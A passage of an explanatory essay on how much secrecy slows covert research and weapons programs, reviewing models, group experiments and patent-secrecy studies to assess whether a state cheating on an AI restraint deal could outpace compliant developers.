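# How much secrecy slows covert research and weapons programs

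## What secrecy costs a research program, and why it matters for an AI restraint deal

Secrecy in a research or weapons program means limiting who may know what the staff do, where they work or, in extreme cases, that the program exists. Governments impose it to keep rivals from copying a weapon, preparing against it or stopping the work. People who have worked under such rules often complain of being slowed down, and many historians agree. How much secrecy slowed them is much less clear. The evidence is scattered across economics, military history, the sociology of science and government accounting, and most of the people who gathered it were studying other questions.

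How much secrecy slows a program matters for a current argument about artificial intelligence. Several groups want a restraint deal, an agreement between states to limit or slow the development of more capable AI, but none exists. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement to slow development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said publicly how anyone would monitor compliance.

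Interest in a firmer arrangement has grown inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that outside experts think the companies want a slowdown that a neutral party can verify, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

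Researchers have already published detailed plans for a restraint deal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training) and any research that leads toward superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a looser scheme, Plan A, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040. Both groups assume that the United States and China will not trust each other, so both have to say what happens if one side cheats.

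Opponents of an AI restraint deal think secret violations would defeat it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing favors AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They say American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. Inspectors could not tell who was complying, because the models are proprietary. The side that complied would also stop learning about the restricted systems while the violator kept learning, so the deal could give the violator an advantage. They advise the United States to go as fast as possible and keep the technology from its adversaries.

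Their precedents are Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. The German case supports their argument less than they suggest, because by their own account the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the political will to respond. Enforcement failed, and secrecy had little to do with it. They also don't ask how fast a violator could make progress while staying hidden.

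Some people who would welcome a slowdown share part of this worry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continued development during a pause could take the lead. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the passage and thinks the company still understates the obstacles.

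The usual reply is that a rival will cheat but won't get very far by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave this reply in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party installs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The team estimates that roughly 99 percent of the computing capacity useful for AI progress sits in large data centers, which states can declare and inspect, and that the rest, even gathered in one place, would be too little to overtake the declared projects within a couple of years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent and the time to a decisive advantage at more than a decade. Both sets of figures come from the same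 team, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Kokotajlo also argues that skeptics who think a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centers to get there in a few months if nobody restrains them. He concludes that these skeptics should find the present situation even more alarming than a deal with some cheating.

As Kokotajlo states it, the reply rests almost entirely on computing capacity. Secrecy would also slow the people working under the dam. If it slows them a lot, the estimate of hidden chips can be off by a fair margin without much harm to the reply. Otherwise, the reply depends almost entirely on getting the chip count right.

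### Covert and classified programs

"Secret program" can mean a covert program, whose sponsor hides its existence from outsiders, or a classified one, whose existence may be public but whose contents are secret. The Soviet biological weapons program was covert. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons work behind Biopreparat, an organization that passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The American hydrogen bomb program was classified. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on the bomb, but the designs stayed secret.

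A program can move from one category to the other. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was covert until August 1945 and classified afterwards. A program can also be hidden from some people but not others. Its sponsor may conceal it from the public and most of its own legislature while a rival's spies read the technical reports.

A project that broke a restraint deal would be covert, but much of the better-documented evidence on secrecy comes from classified programs, and there are several reasons to doubt that it applies to covert ones. Managers of a classified program can advertise jobs, defend a budget in public, sign contracts in the government's name and put up a fenced building. Secrecy hampers them mainly through limits on talking to outsiders and through compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information needed for his or her own task.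 Managers of a covert program face the same limits and must also hide sites, purchases, power use and staff movements from outside observers.

Secrecy could slow a covert project less than it slows known classified work. Covert teams are often small, and thirty people who share one corridor may tell each other everything, while a classified laboratory with thousands of employees restricts information through need-to-know rules and locked filing cabinets. A state could also place a covert project inside a publicly known defense laboratory, where it could use the laboratory's vetted staff and purchasing office.

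Evidence from covert programs has a different flaw. Historians can study only the programs that somebody exposed or a government later admitted to. If clumsy programs get caught more often than competent ones, the record will make secrecy look like more of a hindrance than it is.

### Six ways secrecy can slow the work

Compartmentalization keeps people inside the program from sharing information. Suppose an engineer finds that a part fails when it gets hot, and a chemist in the same program knows why. In an open laboratory, the engineer can learn this at a seminar or over lunch. Under strict compartmentalization, neither knows what the other is working on, so the problem has to reach a manager who is allowed to see both people's work and who recognizes the connection. Until then, the engineer repeats experiments that the chemist has already done.

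Secrecy also limits exchange with outsiders. Staff of a secret program can still read whatever the rest of the world publishes, but they can't ask pointed questions at a conference without revealing what they are working on. They therefore lose much of the tacit knowledge they would gain from outsiders (skill that people acquire through practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not fully convey). How much this slows them depends on how open everyone else is. Plan A would require declared projects to publish their architectures and training methods, and anyone cheating on the deal could read those publications too.

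Secrecy limits whom a program can recruit. A classified program has to vet its candidates, which takes time and excludes some of them. A covert program has a harder time, because it cannot advertise the job and may not be able to describe it until the candidate has accepted. Hiring well-known researchers also risks exposing the program, because foreign intelligence services can notice when they stop publishing and drop out of sight.

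Covert programs buy equipment through front companies and middlemen, often in small lots to avoid notice. They pay more, wait longer, and sometimes receive the wrong goods with no way to complain. They also lose the manufacturer's support, because its technicians cannot come to repair a machine at a secret site.

Planners choose a hidden site because satellites and inspectors will miss it, and only then ask whether it suits the work. Tunneling is slow, and power, cooling and housing all need a cover story. The dam in Kokotajlo's scenario solves the electricity problem, but everything else has to reach the site without attracting attention.

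Secrecy weakens the outside criticism that helps a program drop bad ideas, which is a separate loss from the good ideas it misses by not exchanging work with outsiders. In open science, a referee, a competitor who fails to reproduce a result or a skeptical legislator may stop a poor line of work early. A secret program's sponsor hears mostly from people whose jobs depend on the program continuing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo makes a related argument for publishing the activity logs of research data centers. He says occasional government auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, but rival companies and the public would be reading the same logs and would notice quickly.

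Indirect purchasing and hidden sites barely affect classified programs, while the other four channels affect both classified and covert programs. Money can also offset some of these channels more easily than others. A rich sponsor can pay the smugglers' markup and dig a second tunnel, but it is harder to buy criticism from independent experts who know nothing of the program. These mechanisms are all plausible, but that doesn't show how large their effects are.

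### What counts as a secrecy cost

The secrecy cost of a program is the time, money or quality it loses compared with the same program run openly with the same resources. Nobody observes the open version, so every estimate involves some guess about how it would have fared.

Secrecy can delay a program's result, make the same result more expensive to reach by the same date, or lower the quality of what the program achieves with a fixed date and budget. Managers trade these effects against each other, so a study that measures only one of them is unreliable. For example, a government in a hurry might pay two separated teams to solve the same problem, because neither is allowed to learn the other's method, and still finish on schedule. A historian who measured only delay would miss the extra money spent on the second team.

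The need to hide also limits how big a program can grow, since each additional truckload of smuggled chips raises the risk of discovery. Because the definition specifies the "same resources," it counts this limit as a shortage of resources and excludes it from the secrecy cost, even though secrecy causes it. For AI, the limit on size may well be the larger of the two effects, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on it.

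A secret program may be slow for reasons other than secrecy. States that ran secret weapons programs were often poor, short of trained engineers or under sanctions, and would have been slow working openly too. Chinese AI companies work openly, and most let anyone download their best models, yet 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months. It also reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Suppose a hidden Chinese project reached some capability eighteen months after the American leaders. About six months of that lag would have existed anyway, and part of the remaining year would come from having fewer chips than the big Chinese companies have. Only the rest would be due to secrecy.

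The opposite mistake is also possible. A secret program that finished quickly may have had a sponsor rich enough to pay for a way around every obstacle, and it might have finished even sooner if the sponsor had spent the same money openly.

### Two comparisons to keep apart

A covert AI project can be slower than unrestrained open developers but still faster than open developers who are keeping to the deal. People often mix up these two comparisons when they argue about cheating.

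To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an open project with the covert project's chips and staff would need six years to reach a dangerous capability, and that secrecy adds 50%, for a total of nine. If unrestrained developers would reach that capability in two years, the covert project gets there seven years after them and hardly matters. If a deal keeps the open frontier (the most capable AI development in declared facilities) from reaching it for twelve years, the same covert project gets there three years before the open frontier does.

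In general, let $T$ be the time the project would take if its sponsor ran it openly on the same resources, $s$ the delay from secrecy as a fraction of that time, and $D$ the time the open frontier takes under the deal. The covert project gets there first whenever

$$T(1+s) < D.$$

In the example, secrecy would have to double the cheat's time ($s = 1$) just to produce a tie. Past secret programs provide evidence only about $s$. The value of $T$ depends mostly on chips, researchers and available methods, and the negotiators largely choose $D$.

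In his dilemma, Kokotajlo compares a hidden project with unrestrained work. This gives people who fear hidden projects a reason to fear an open race more, but it does not show that a hidden project would lose to developers who have agreed to go slowly. He bases that claim on the small amount of leftover computing capacity and limits it to the short term. Over decades, he says, a hidden project could do "all sorts of things". Dodge and Hochberg address the comparison with restrained developers when they describe a compliant party that stops learning, but they do not estimate $T$ or $s$ to show how soon the violator pulls ahead.

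How much a slowdown from secrecy helps therefore depends on how tightly the deal restricts open work. Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, open projects do not reach the dangerous capability while the halt lasts. A covert project that makes steady progress will eventually get there unless somebody finds it, and a larger slowdown gives inspectors more time to look. Plan A lets the declared projects continue, so a covert project has to reach the capability before they do. Alexander infers in Astral Codex Ten that the parties need to get what they want from the deal within the decade or so that the hidden project would take. He adds that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to cheat.

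## Models and group experiments on restricted communication

Secret programs differ from open ones in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of secrecy. Theorists and experimenters avoid this problem by simulating a group or assembling one in a laboratory, then changing only who may tell what to whom. They have found that restricting communication usually slows a group down but sometimes leads it to a better answer.

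### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The physicist Niels Bohr said that secrecy suits dictatorships and that democracies should use openness as their weapon. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, quoted the remark approvingly in *Secrecy in Science* (Teller, 1987), which called for a policy of openness. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, took the title of his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) from Bohr's remark. He argued that a country weakens itself in a long peacetime rivalry by keeping its military technology secret. He accepted that openness helps the adversary, but thought it helps the open country more.

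His argument starts from Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. Trial means considering unexpected ideas. Hierarchies are bad at this, and an inventor usually gets around them by first convincing people outside. In a secret project, the inventor is allowed to approach few outsiders.

Kantrowitz separates ordinary mistakes, which staff can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, and the more powerful side wins. He expects this to do the most harm in programs that attempt a large advance, because they need a lot of trial and error, while a small advance needs mostly planning.

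Kantrowitz also thinks the harm grows with time. Officials discover that classification can hide waste and mistakes, their colleagues see them get away with it, and the habit spreads. Since this takes years, an organization created in an emergency may work well in secret for a while. He thinks American wartime science benefited from this, and that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the Second World War with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

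Kantrowitz offers little evidence for these claims. He notes that technology developed fastest in the most open societies, but those societies were also rich and commercial. His most specific example is cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz infers that the agency expected foreign secret services to miss what a small open group would find, and he asks why American secret services should do any better. The NSA probably did do better in at least one case, since it seems to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it.

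Private companies also pose a problem for Kantrowitz's theory, since most hide their products until launch and many innovate quickly. He could answer that customers eventually punish a company for errors it refuses to give up, while a secret weapons program has no such customers. His claim that secret programs decay is harder to defend, because the NSA and the large defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it is far from obvious that they have become steadily worse at their work. The wartime exception also makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that a successful secret program was too young to have decayed.

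Even if Kantrowitz is right about whole countries, the staff of a single hidden project can still read published criticism of similar approaches. They lose only the criticism outsiders would have made of their own work, and Kantrowitz gives no way to estimate how much that is worth.

### A model in which secrecy helps

Kantrowitz wrote that classified projects in peacetime have a very bad record of rejecting imaginative suggestions. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue that secrecy can save such suggestions from rejection. They use a principal-agent model, a mathematical description of one person delegating work to another. The principal is a manager in a government agency, and the agent is a researcher with an idea.

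The researcher first chooses whether to drop the idea, ask the manager to approve a pilot study, or run the pilot without telling him. A pilot improves the project somewhat and gives a noisy indication of whether it would do good or harm. The manager then decides whether to develop and deploy the project. Both the pilot and the deployment carry political damage, such as blame for wasted money, unethical experiments or a fatal accident. Whoever authorizes a step suffers all of its damage, and the other person suffers only a fraction $x$ of it, since ignorance is a partial excuse.

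Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a pilot turns out well enough to persuade the manager, $V$ the expected value of a project that passes, $k$ the political cost of the pilot and $c$ that of deployment. Suppose that the two people have identical costs and that the manager would never deploy the idea untested. He refuses an open request for a pilot when

$$\lambda (V - c) < k,$$

while the researcher is willing to run one in secret when

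$$\lambda (V - xc) > k.$$

The second condition is easier to meet, because the manager will bear most of the cost of deployment. Suppose, using invented figures, that $\lambda = 0.2$, $V = 100$, $c = 60$, $k = 10$ and $x = 0.1$. If the researcher asks for permission, the manager expects to gain 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8 from a pilot that costs him 10, so he refuses. If she goes ahead without asking, she expects to gain 0.2 × (100 − 6) = 18.8 for the same cost of 10. The manager then bears a cost of only 1 for the pilot, and his expected net gain is 7.

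The principal therefore has a good reason not to ask what the agent is doing, even if he could find out without any effort. Once he knew, he would have to either stop the work and get nothing or take responsibility for it and expect a loss. Joseph and Poznansky call this a "don't-ask-don't-tell" equilibrium. In most principal-agent models the agent hides things because her goals differ from the principal's, but in this one their goals can be the same.

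Secrecy makes no difference to a safe and uncontroversial idea, because the manager would approve it anyway. It matters for two kinds of long shot. The first is an idea that nobody knows will help or do harm, so a pilot can change the manager's mind. The second is an idea that looks very promising but requires objectionable research to test. If scientists already understand an idea well and expect little from it, a pilot is unlikely to persuade anyone, so the researcher doesn't run one. Joseph and Poznansky therefore expect secret agencies to abandon a larger share of their ideas after a pilot than open agencies do, and occasionally to produce something radical.

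The benefit ends after the pilot. The researcher then has to show her results to the manager, and Joseph and Poznansky expect that even secretive agencies may share a project more widely when they refine it. They think open organizations have the advantage at that stage. The early benefit also depends on the researcher reporting honestly, since nobody else saw the pilot. Joseph and Poznansky show that the manager can trust a researcher who doesn't mind controversial experiments but would hate to see a bad project deployed. They call such people "unscrupulous patriots", and an agency can't count on having many of them.

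Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two CIA programs of the early Cold War, the MKULTRA experiments on mind control and the CORONA reconnaissance satellite. Two selected cases can show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is. The model concerns whether anyone tries an idea at all, not how long the work takes, so it gives no estimate of $s$, the fractional delay from secrecy. A government that orders a covert AI project has already accepted the political risk, so the researchers have much less need to hide a first pilot from the people who ordered it.

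### Simulated networks of researchers

Researchers have used other models, without managers or blame, to study how quickly results should spread among people working on the same problem. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 problem solvers, each looking for a good combination of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so many combinations were better than all similar ones but not the best overall. In each round, a solver copied its contacts' best solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise, the solver tried changing one choice and kept the change if the result improved.

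When everyone could see everyone else's work, the group improved quickly and then got stuck, because its members had all copied the same fairly good solution. Sparser networks improved more slowly but kept a variety of solutions for longer and ended up with better ones. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best. Sparse networks had a long-run advantage only on complex problems, because when each choice can be judged separately, copying the current leader never keeps a group from finding a better solution.

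The same year, Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* reached a similar result for scientists choosing between two methods. In one example, four medical researchers (or four teams), A to D, can use an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that is in fact better. Using the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. Each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better, so at first only C and D try the new one. Each trial of the new treatment has a 60 percent chance of correctly favoring it and a 40 percent chance of misleading, and the first two trials both mislead. Each researcher then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

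| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after hearing both results | Belief after seeing only her own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share their results, all four fall below one half and go back to the old treatment, so they learn nothing more about the new one and never discover their mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D doesn't hear about C's result, she stays above one half and runs another trial. Zollman ends the example there, but the same assumptions imply that D, relying only on her own trials, has a one in three chance of staying with the better treatment for good.

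Silence also hurts the group in this example. There is a 36 percent chance that both of the first trials of the new, better treatment go well. If everyone hears about it, A's belief rises to 0.53 and B's to 0.68, and all four use the new treatment in the next round. If nobody shares results, A and B stay with the old treatment forever, because they learn nothing about the new one from their own work. The group does best with enough contact to spread a good result eventually, but not so much that everyone gives up on the new treatment after two unlucky trials.

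Zollman then ran more simulations, 10,000 for each network. He compared a ring, in which each scientist hears only from two neighbors, with a wheel, which adds one scientist in contact with everybody, and with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone else. The ring settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. He also tried every possible network of up to six scientists. Among the six-scientist networks, the chance of success ranged from roughly 80 to 90 percent, while the average time to success varied several-fold.

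When the old method is better, the members of every connected network eventually find that out, and cutting links only delays them. The most reliable networks had few links but were still connected. In four of the top five, removing any link would have split the group in two. Strict compartmentalization can split a group this way, and Zollman's results don't support it.

The benefit is also fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the simulations with a wider range of assumptions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016). Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent. With six scientists and a new method that worked 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage in reliability shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53 percent it disappeared. Larger groups and larger batches of data also reduced the advantage.

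Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring less reliable than the complete network, but they found that sparse communication slows the group and brings no particular benefit unless the problem is very hard. They conclude that any community has better ways to improve its research than cutting contact. Engineers choosing between two designs will often face a difference much larger than a tenth of a percentage point, so cutting contact would usually only slow them down.

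All these models also assume that each member could in principle solve the whole problem alone. In weapons programs, however, one group makes the explosive, another the fuse and a third the casing. Angere and Olsson (2016) set such cases aside in their work on networks. They write that communication is essential when groups each take part of a question, because nobody can answer it until the groups pool their findings. The case for restricting contact therefore applies to rival teams with the same assignment, but not to an engineer and a chemist who each know half of why a part failed.

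### Experiments with people

The earliest well-known experiment, Leavitt's *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance* (1951), used this kind of divided task. It placed 100 male undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 20 groups of five. Each man had a card with five symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Partitions separated the men, who could pass written notes only through the slots that Leavitt left open. He tested a circle, a chain, a Y shape and a wheel whose center exchanged notes with everyone else. Five groups used each pattern, and each group played 15 rounds.

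In Leavitt's experiment, the circle groups sent the most messages and made the most errors. The wheel groups quickly settled on sending everything to the man in the center, and their fastest rounds were faster than the circle's, although average times differed little. The men on the rim of the wheel enjoyed the work least. A compartmentalized program resembles the wheel, because only the manager in the center sees all the pieces. But Leavitt's task, finding a shared symbol, is easy for whoever has all the cards. In *Communication Networks* (1964), Shaw reviewed later experiments and found that wheels tended to do better on simple tasks and decentralized groups on complex ones, where the person in the center had too much to handle. Leavitt also had no group in which everyone could write to everyone, so his results don't compare restricted and free communication.

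Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested the idea that slow communication preserves variety. They ran 256 online sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil. Each player could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. Because everyone had the same number of contacts, the networks differed only in how fast a discovery could travel through the group. The map had a high peak that was hard to find and lower, distracting ones. Based on earlier simulations, slow networks should have done better on such a map, but the fast networks did. Mason and Watts attribute this discrepancy to how people chose between copying and exploring, which did not match the simple rule that simulated agents follow.

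Derex and Boyd (2016) found the opposite in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*. Groups of six played a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make remedies. Two separate lines of development each produced better and better remedies, but the best ones combined products from both. In some groups all six players could see each other's discoveries, while in others they worked in subgroups with limited contact. The fully connected groups tended to follow one line and neglect the other. More of the partly connected groups developed both lines and went on to make more complex remedies.

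The two results may conflict less than they appear to. The oil players gained by spreading news of one good location, while the remedy players needed two different things to exist before anyone could combine them. Even then, the separated players had to come into contact to combine them. Partial contact also worked better in an experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), where a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones, produced smaller individual and group errors than a complete network. That contradicted a standard model in which people average their neighbors' opinions. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review that covers this experiment, Zollman (2025) concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because so much depends on the kind of problem.

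The experiment closest to real research varied when people disclosed their work. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, divided 733 participants into groups and had them write software for a problem in computational biology, with cash prizes for the best entries. Participants could see and reuse each other's intermediate solutions during the contest under early disclosure, but only after it ended under late disclosure.

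With early disclosure, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, but average performance was higher because they concentrated on approaches that had already worked well. With late disclosure, more people took part, worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches, and their results varied more. They probably worked harder partly because they didn't have to show rivals their work early. Salaried staff in a secret program have less reason to worry about rivals seeing their work, so secrecy might not make them work harder, but they would still lose the chance to build on each other's unfinished solutions.

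### From an hour in the laboratory to years in a program

Unlike historians of weapons programs, experimenters can assign people to networks at random, so they know that differences in communication caused the differences in results, at least on average. The experiments are good evidence that separating teams can preserve useful variety, and equally good evidence that it sometimes just slows everyone down. The result can easily change with the task, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how much secrecy slows work.

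Zollman points out that an experimenter may be able to rearrange communication among five or ten people but would struggle to do it for thousands. Copying is also much easier in the experimental tasks than in real laboratories. A player who sees a better remedy or drilling location can use it immediately, whereas a laboratory that hears of a better process may need months of practice to make it work. Most of the tasks last a few hours at most. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which a few young physicists spent years designing an atomic bomb from public information, is a rare longer trial, but nobody varied how freely they could talk to each other.

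Some of these simplifications make separation look worse than it would be in a real program, and others make it look better. A player usually learns at once how good a solution is, while a weapons laboratory may wait a year for one ambiguous test result. Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse communication helps more when batches of data are small, so a program with few tests might gain more from separate teams than these volunteers did. But most of the newer experiments give everyone the same complete problem, which leaves out the main disadvantage of compartmentalization in a program that divides its work.

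The volunteers also had very little to lose. None had spent ten years defending a design, needed it to succeed to keep a budget, or could classify a bad result to hide it from a critic. Kantrowitz's argument depends on people with such interests and on habits that take years to spread, so these experiments don't test it.

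## Natural experiments with patent secrecy and divided scientific communities

Economists have studied several cases in which inventors and scientists lost contact with each other for years, rather than the hour or two that volunteers do in laboratory studies. These cases are natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not for similar people, for reasons that have little to do with how productive any of them are. If a boycott cuts one field off from foreign research but barely affects a neighboring field, and the isolated field's output then drops relative to its neighbor's, the isolation probably caused the drop.

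The history of a single secret program offers no such neighbor for comparison. Correlations across many scientists don't solve the problem either. Papers that cite the newest important research are more likely to become hits, but according to a VoxEU article on science in the First World War, this may only mean that highly productive scientists mostly cite each other.

### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

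In July 1940, Congress gave the US Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. According to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), an examiner who thought an application was relevant to national defense forwarded it to a special office, where reviewers from the military and three civilian war agencies could read it. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office stopped examining the application and forbade the applicant to disclose the invention. The applicant could not appeal and, from 1941, risked two years in prison for disobeying.

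The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak years, they covered more than half of the patents in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once, keeping a few hundred that mostly concerned nuclear energy.

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting citations, the references in later patents to earlier ones. Examiners added most of these citations to point out closely related work, so a citation indicates that somebody later invented something similar, whether or not the later inventor had read the earlier patent. Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because the reviewers had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

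The secrecy orders shared an end date, so earlier applications spent longer under them. On average, an order delayed the patent by about two and a half years for applications from 1940 and by almost nothing for those from 1945. Gross therefore compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class and filing year, and looked at how the difference changed over the war. His records identify 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. They also include 13,131 patents that the reviewers had considered and left open, which he could use to check whether sensitive inventions followed the same pattern without an order.

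Over the whole sample, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent ever received a citation. But it did have an effect among owners without a contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main funder of wartime research. Their secret patents from 1940 were less likely to receive a citation than comparable open patents, while those from 1945 were more likely. The difference between the two years was about 13 percentage points, in a group where 86 percent of patents received at least one citation. Patents that reviewers considered but left open showed no such pattern.

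Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and later inventors cited secret and non-secret patents about equally. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but that the original ideas were not permanently lost.

He found no effect for OSRD contractors, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out one as large as 13 points. Contractors may have lost less because they could ask permission to show a secret invention to other trusted people, especially military suppliers. They also had a government customer who wanted the work to continue, so this permission may not explain the whole difference.

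To study commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems from the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10 percent of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by the 1949 edition there was no significant difference between the two groups. The evidence comes from one company, and customers may have bought substitutes.

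Secrecy orders also led some firms to stop patenting in the affected fields. Relative to their prewar records, firms whose wartime applications in a field were all under secrecy orders were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than firms with hardly any applications under orders. The effect lasted until at least 1960, and small firms and those without OSRD contracts accounted for most of it. Patent data can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross thinks many did less research, because large firms would have reacted more strongly if firms had only switched from patents to trade secrets.

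The main threat to the citation result is a change in the reviewers' standards. If they became more selective during the war, the secret patents from 1945 would be better inventions and would receive more citations for that reason alone. Gross found little sign of this. The share of reviewed applications that were made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests looser standards, although examiners may also have stopped forwarding the weaker cases. He also found no effect on owners' citations of their own patents, which secrecy should not change because owners already know about their inventions.

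Gross also sees little of what other inventors did while the orders were in force, because American patents didn't list citations until February 1947. He can't say much about the total effect on American invention either, because the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent, though the Patent Office now uses it rarely. Gross reports 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) uses orders under the act to study what happens while an invention is still secret.

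An ideal experiment would publish an invention in one world, keep it secret in another, and count the inventions that build on it in each. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, De Rassenfosse and colleagues instead studied the earlier patents that secret inventions built on. Suppose an inventor improves on a 1980 antenna patent and receives a secrecy order. Other people can still cite the 1980 patent, but they can't learn from the improvement. The researchers compared such patents with others from the same class and year that had received the same number of citations by the time of the improvement, but whose improvements stayed open.

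De Rassenfosse and colleagues started with 2,542 secret patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. After excluding patents with foreign owners, poor matches and orders of three years or less, they had 505 older patents with a secret successor and 1,244 with an open one. While the order was in force, the older patents with a secret successor received about 1.35 fewer citations, a reduction of roughly a third. The paper reports 41 percent, which is relative to the average of 3.3 citations across both groups. Relative to the open group's average of 3.7, the reduction is closer to 36 percent, and a statistical model better suited to small counts gives 29 percent.

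The gap kept growing after the orders ended, reaching about 2.5 citations five years later. A measure based on the similarity of patent texts also declined, so the result does not depend on how examiners chose their citations.

Inventions under secrecy orders may differ from the open inventions that de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched to them. Research that leads toward a missile part may have few civilian uses, and would then attract less follow-on work even if everyone could read about it. As a check, they looked at orders that lasted less than a year. The Patent Office did not publish applications before granting them in this period, and examination usually took about two years, so a short order hid nothing that would otherwise have been public. They found no significant effect for these short orders. This weakens the concern but does not rule it out, because inventions that the military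 wants to hide for ten years may have fewer civilian uses than those it releases after a few months.

Inventors might also have continued the work without patenting it because they feared a secrecy order. If so, citations should have fallen most among defense contractors, who know the system best. But they fell by about 27 percent of the average among Department of Defense contractors and by about 70 percent among everyone else. De Rassenfosse and colleagues take this as evidence that inventive work itself declined. The result also fits Gross's finding that secrecy did less damage around wartime contractors, although Gross studied contractors that owned secret patents, while De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied contractors that might have built on one.

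The loss of citations also varied with distance from the older patent's owner. It was clear among organizations more than 500 kilometers away but not significant among those closer. People who work near each other may learn what they need without the document. However, the estimates for nearby organizations are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate loss.

### The boycott of German science

The First World War divided scientists much more broadly than any patent office could. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the split between the Allies and the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists organized a boycott that kept scientists from the Central Powers out of most international associations and conferences. They relaxed it gradually and ended it in 1926.

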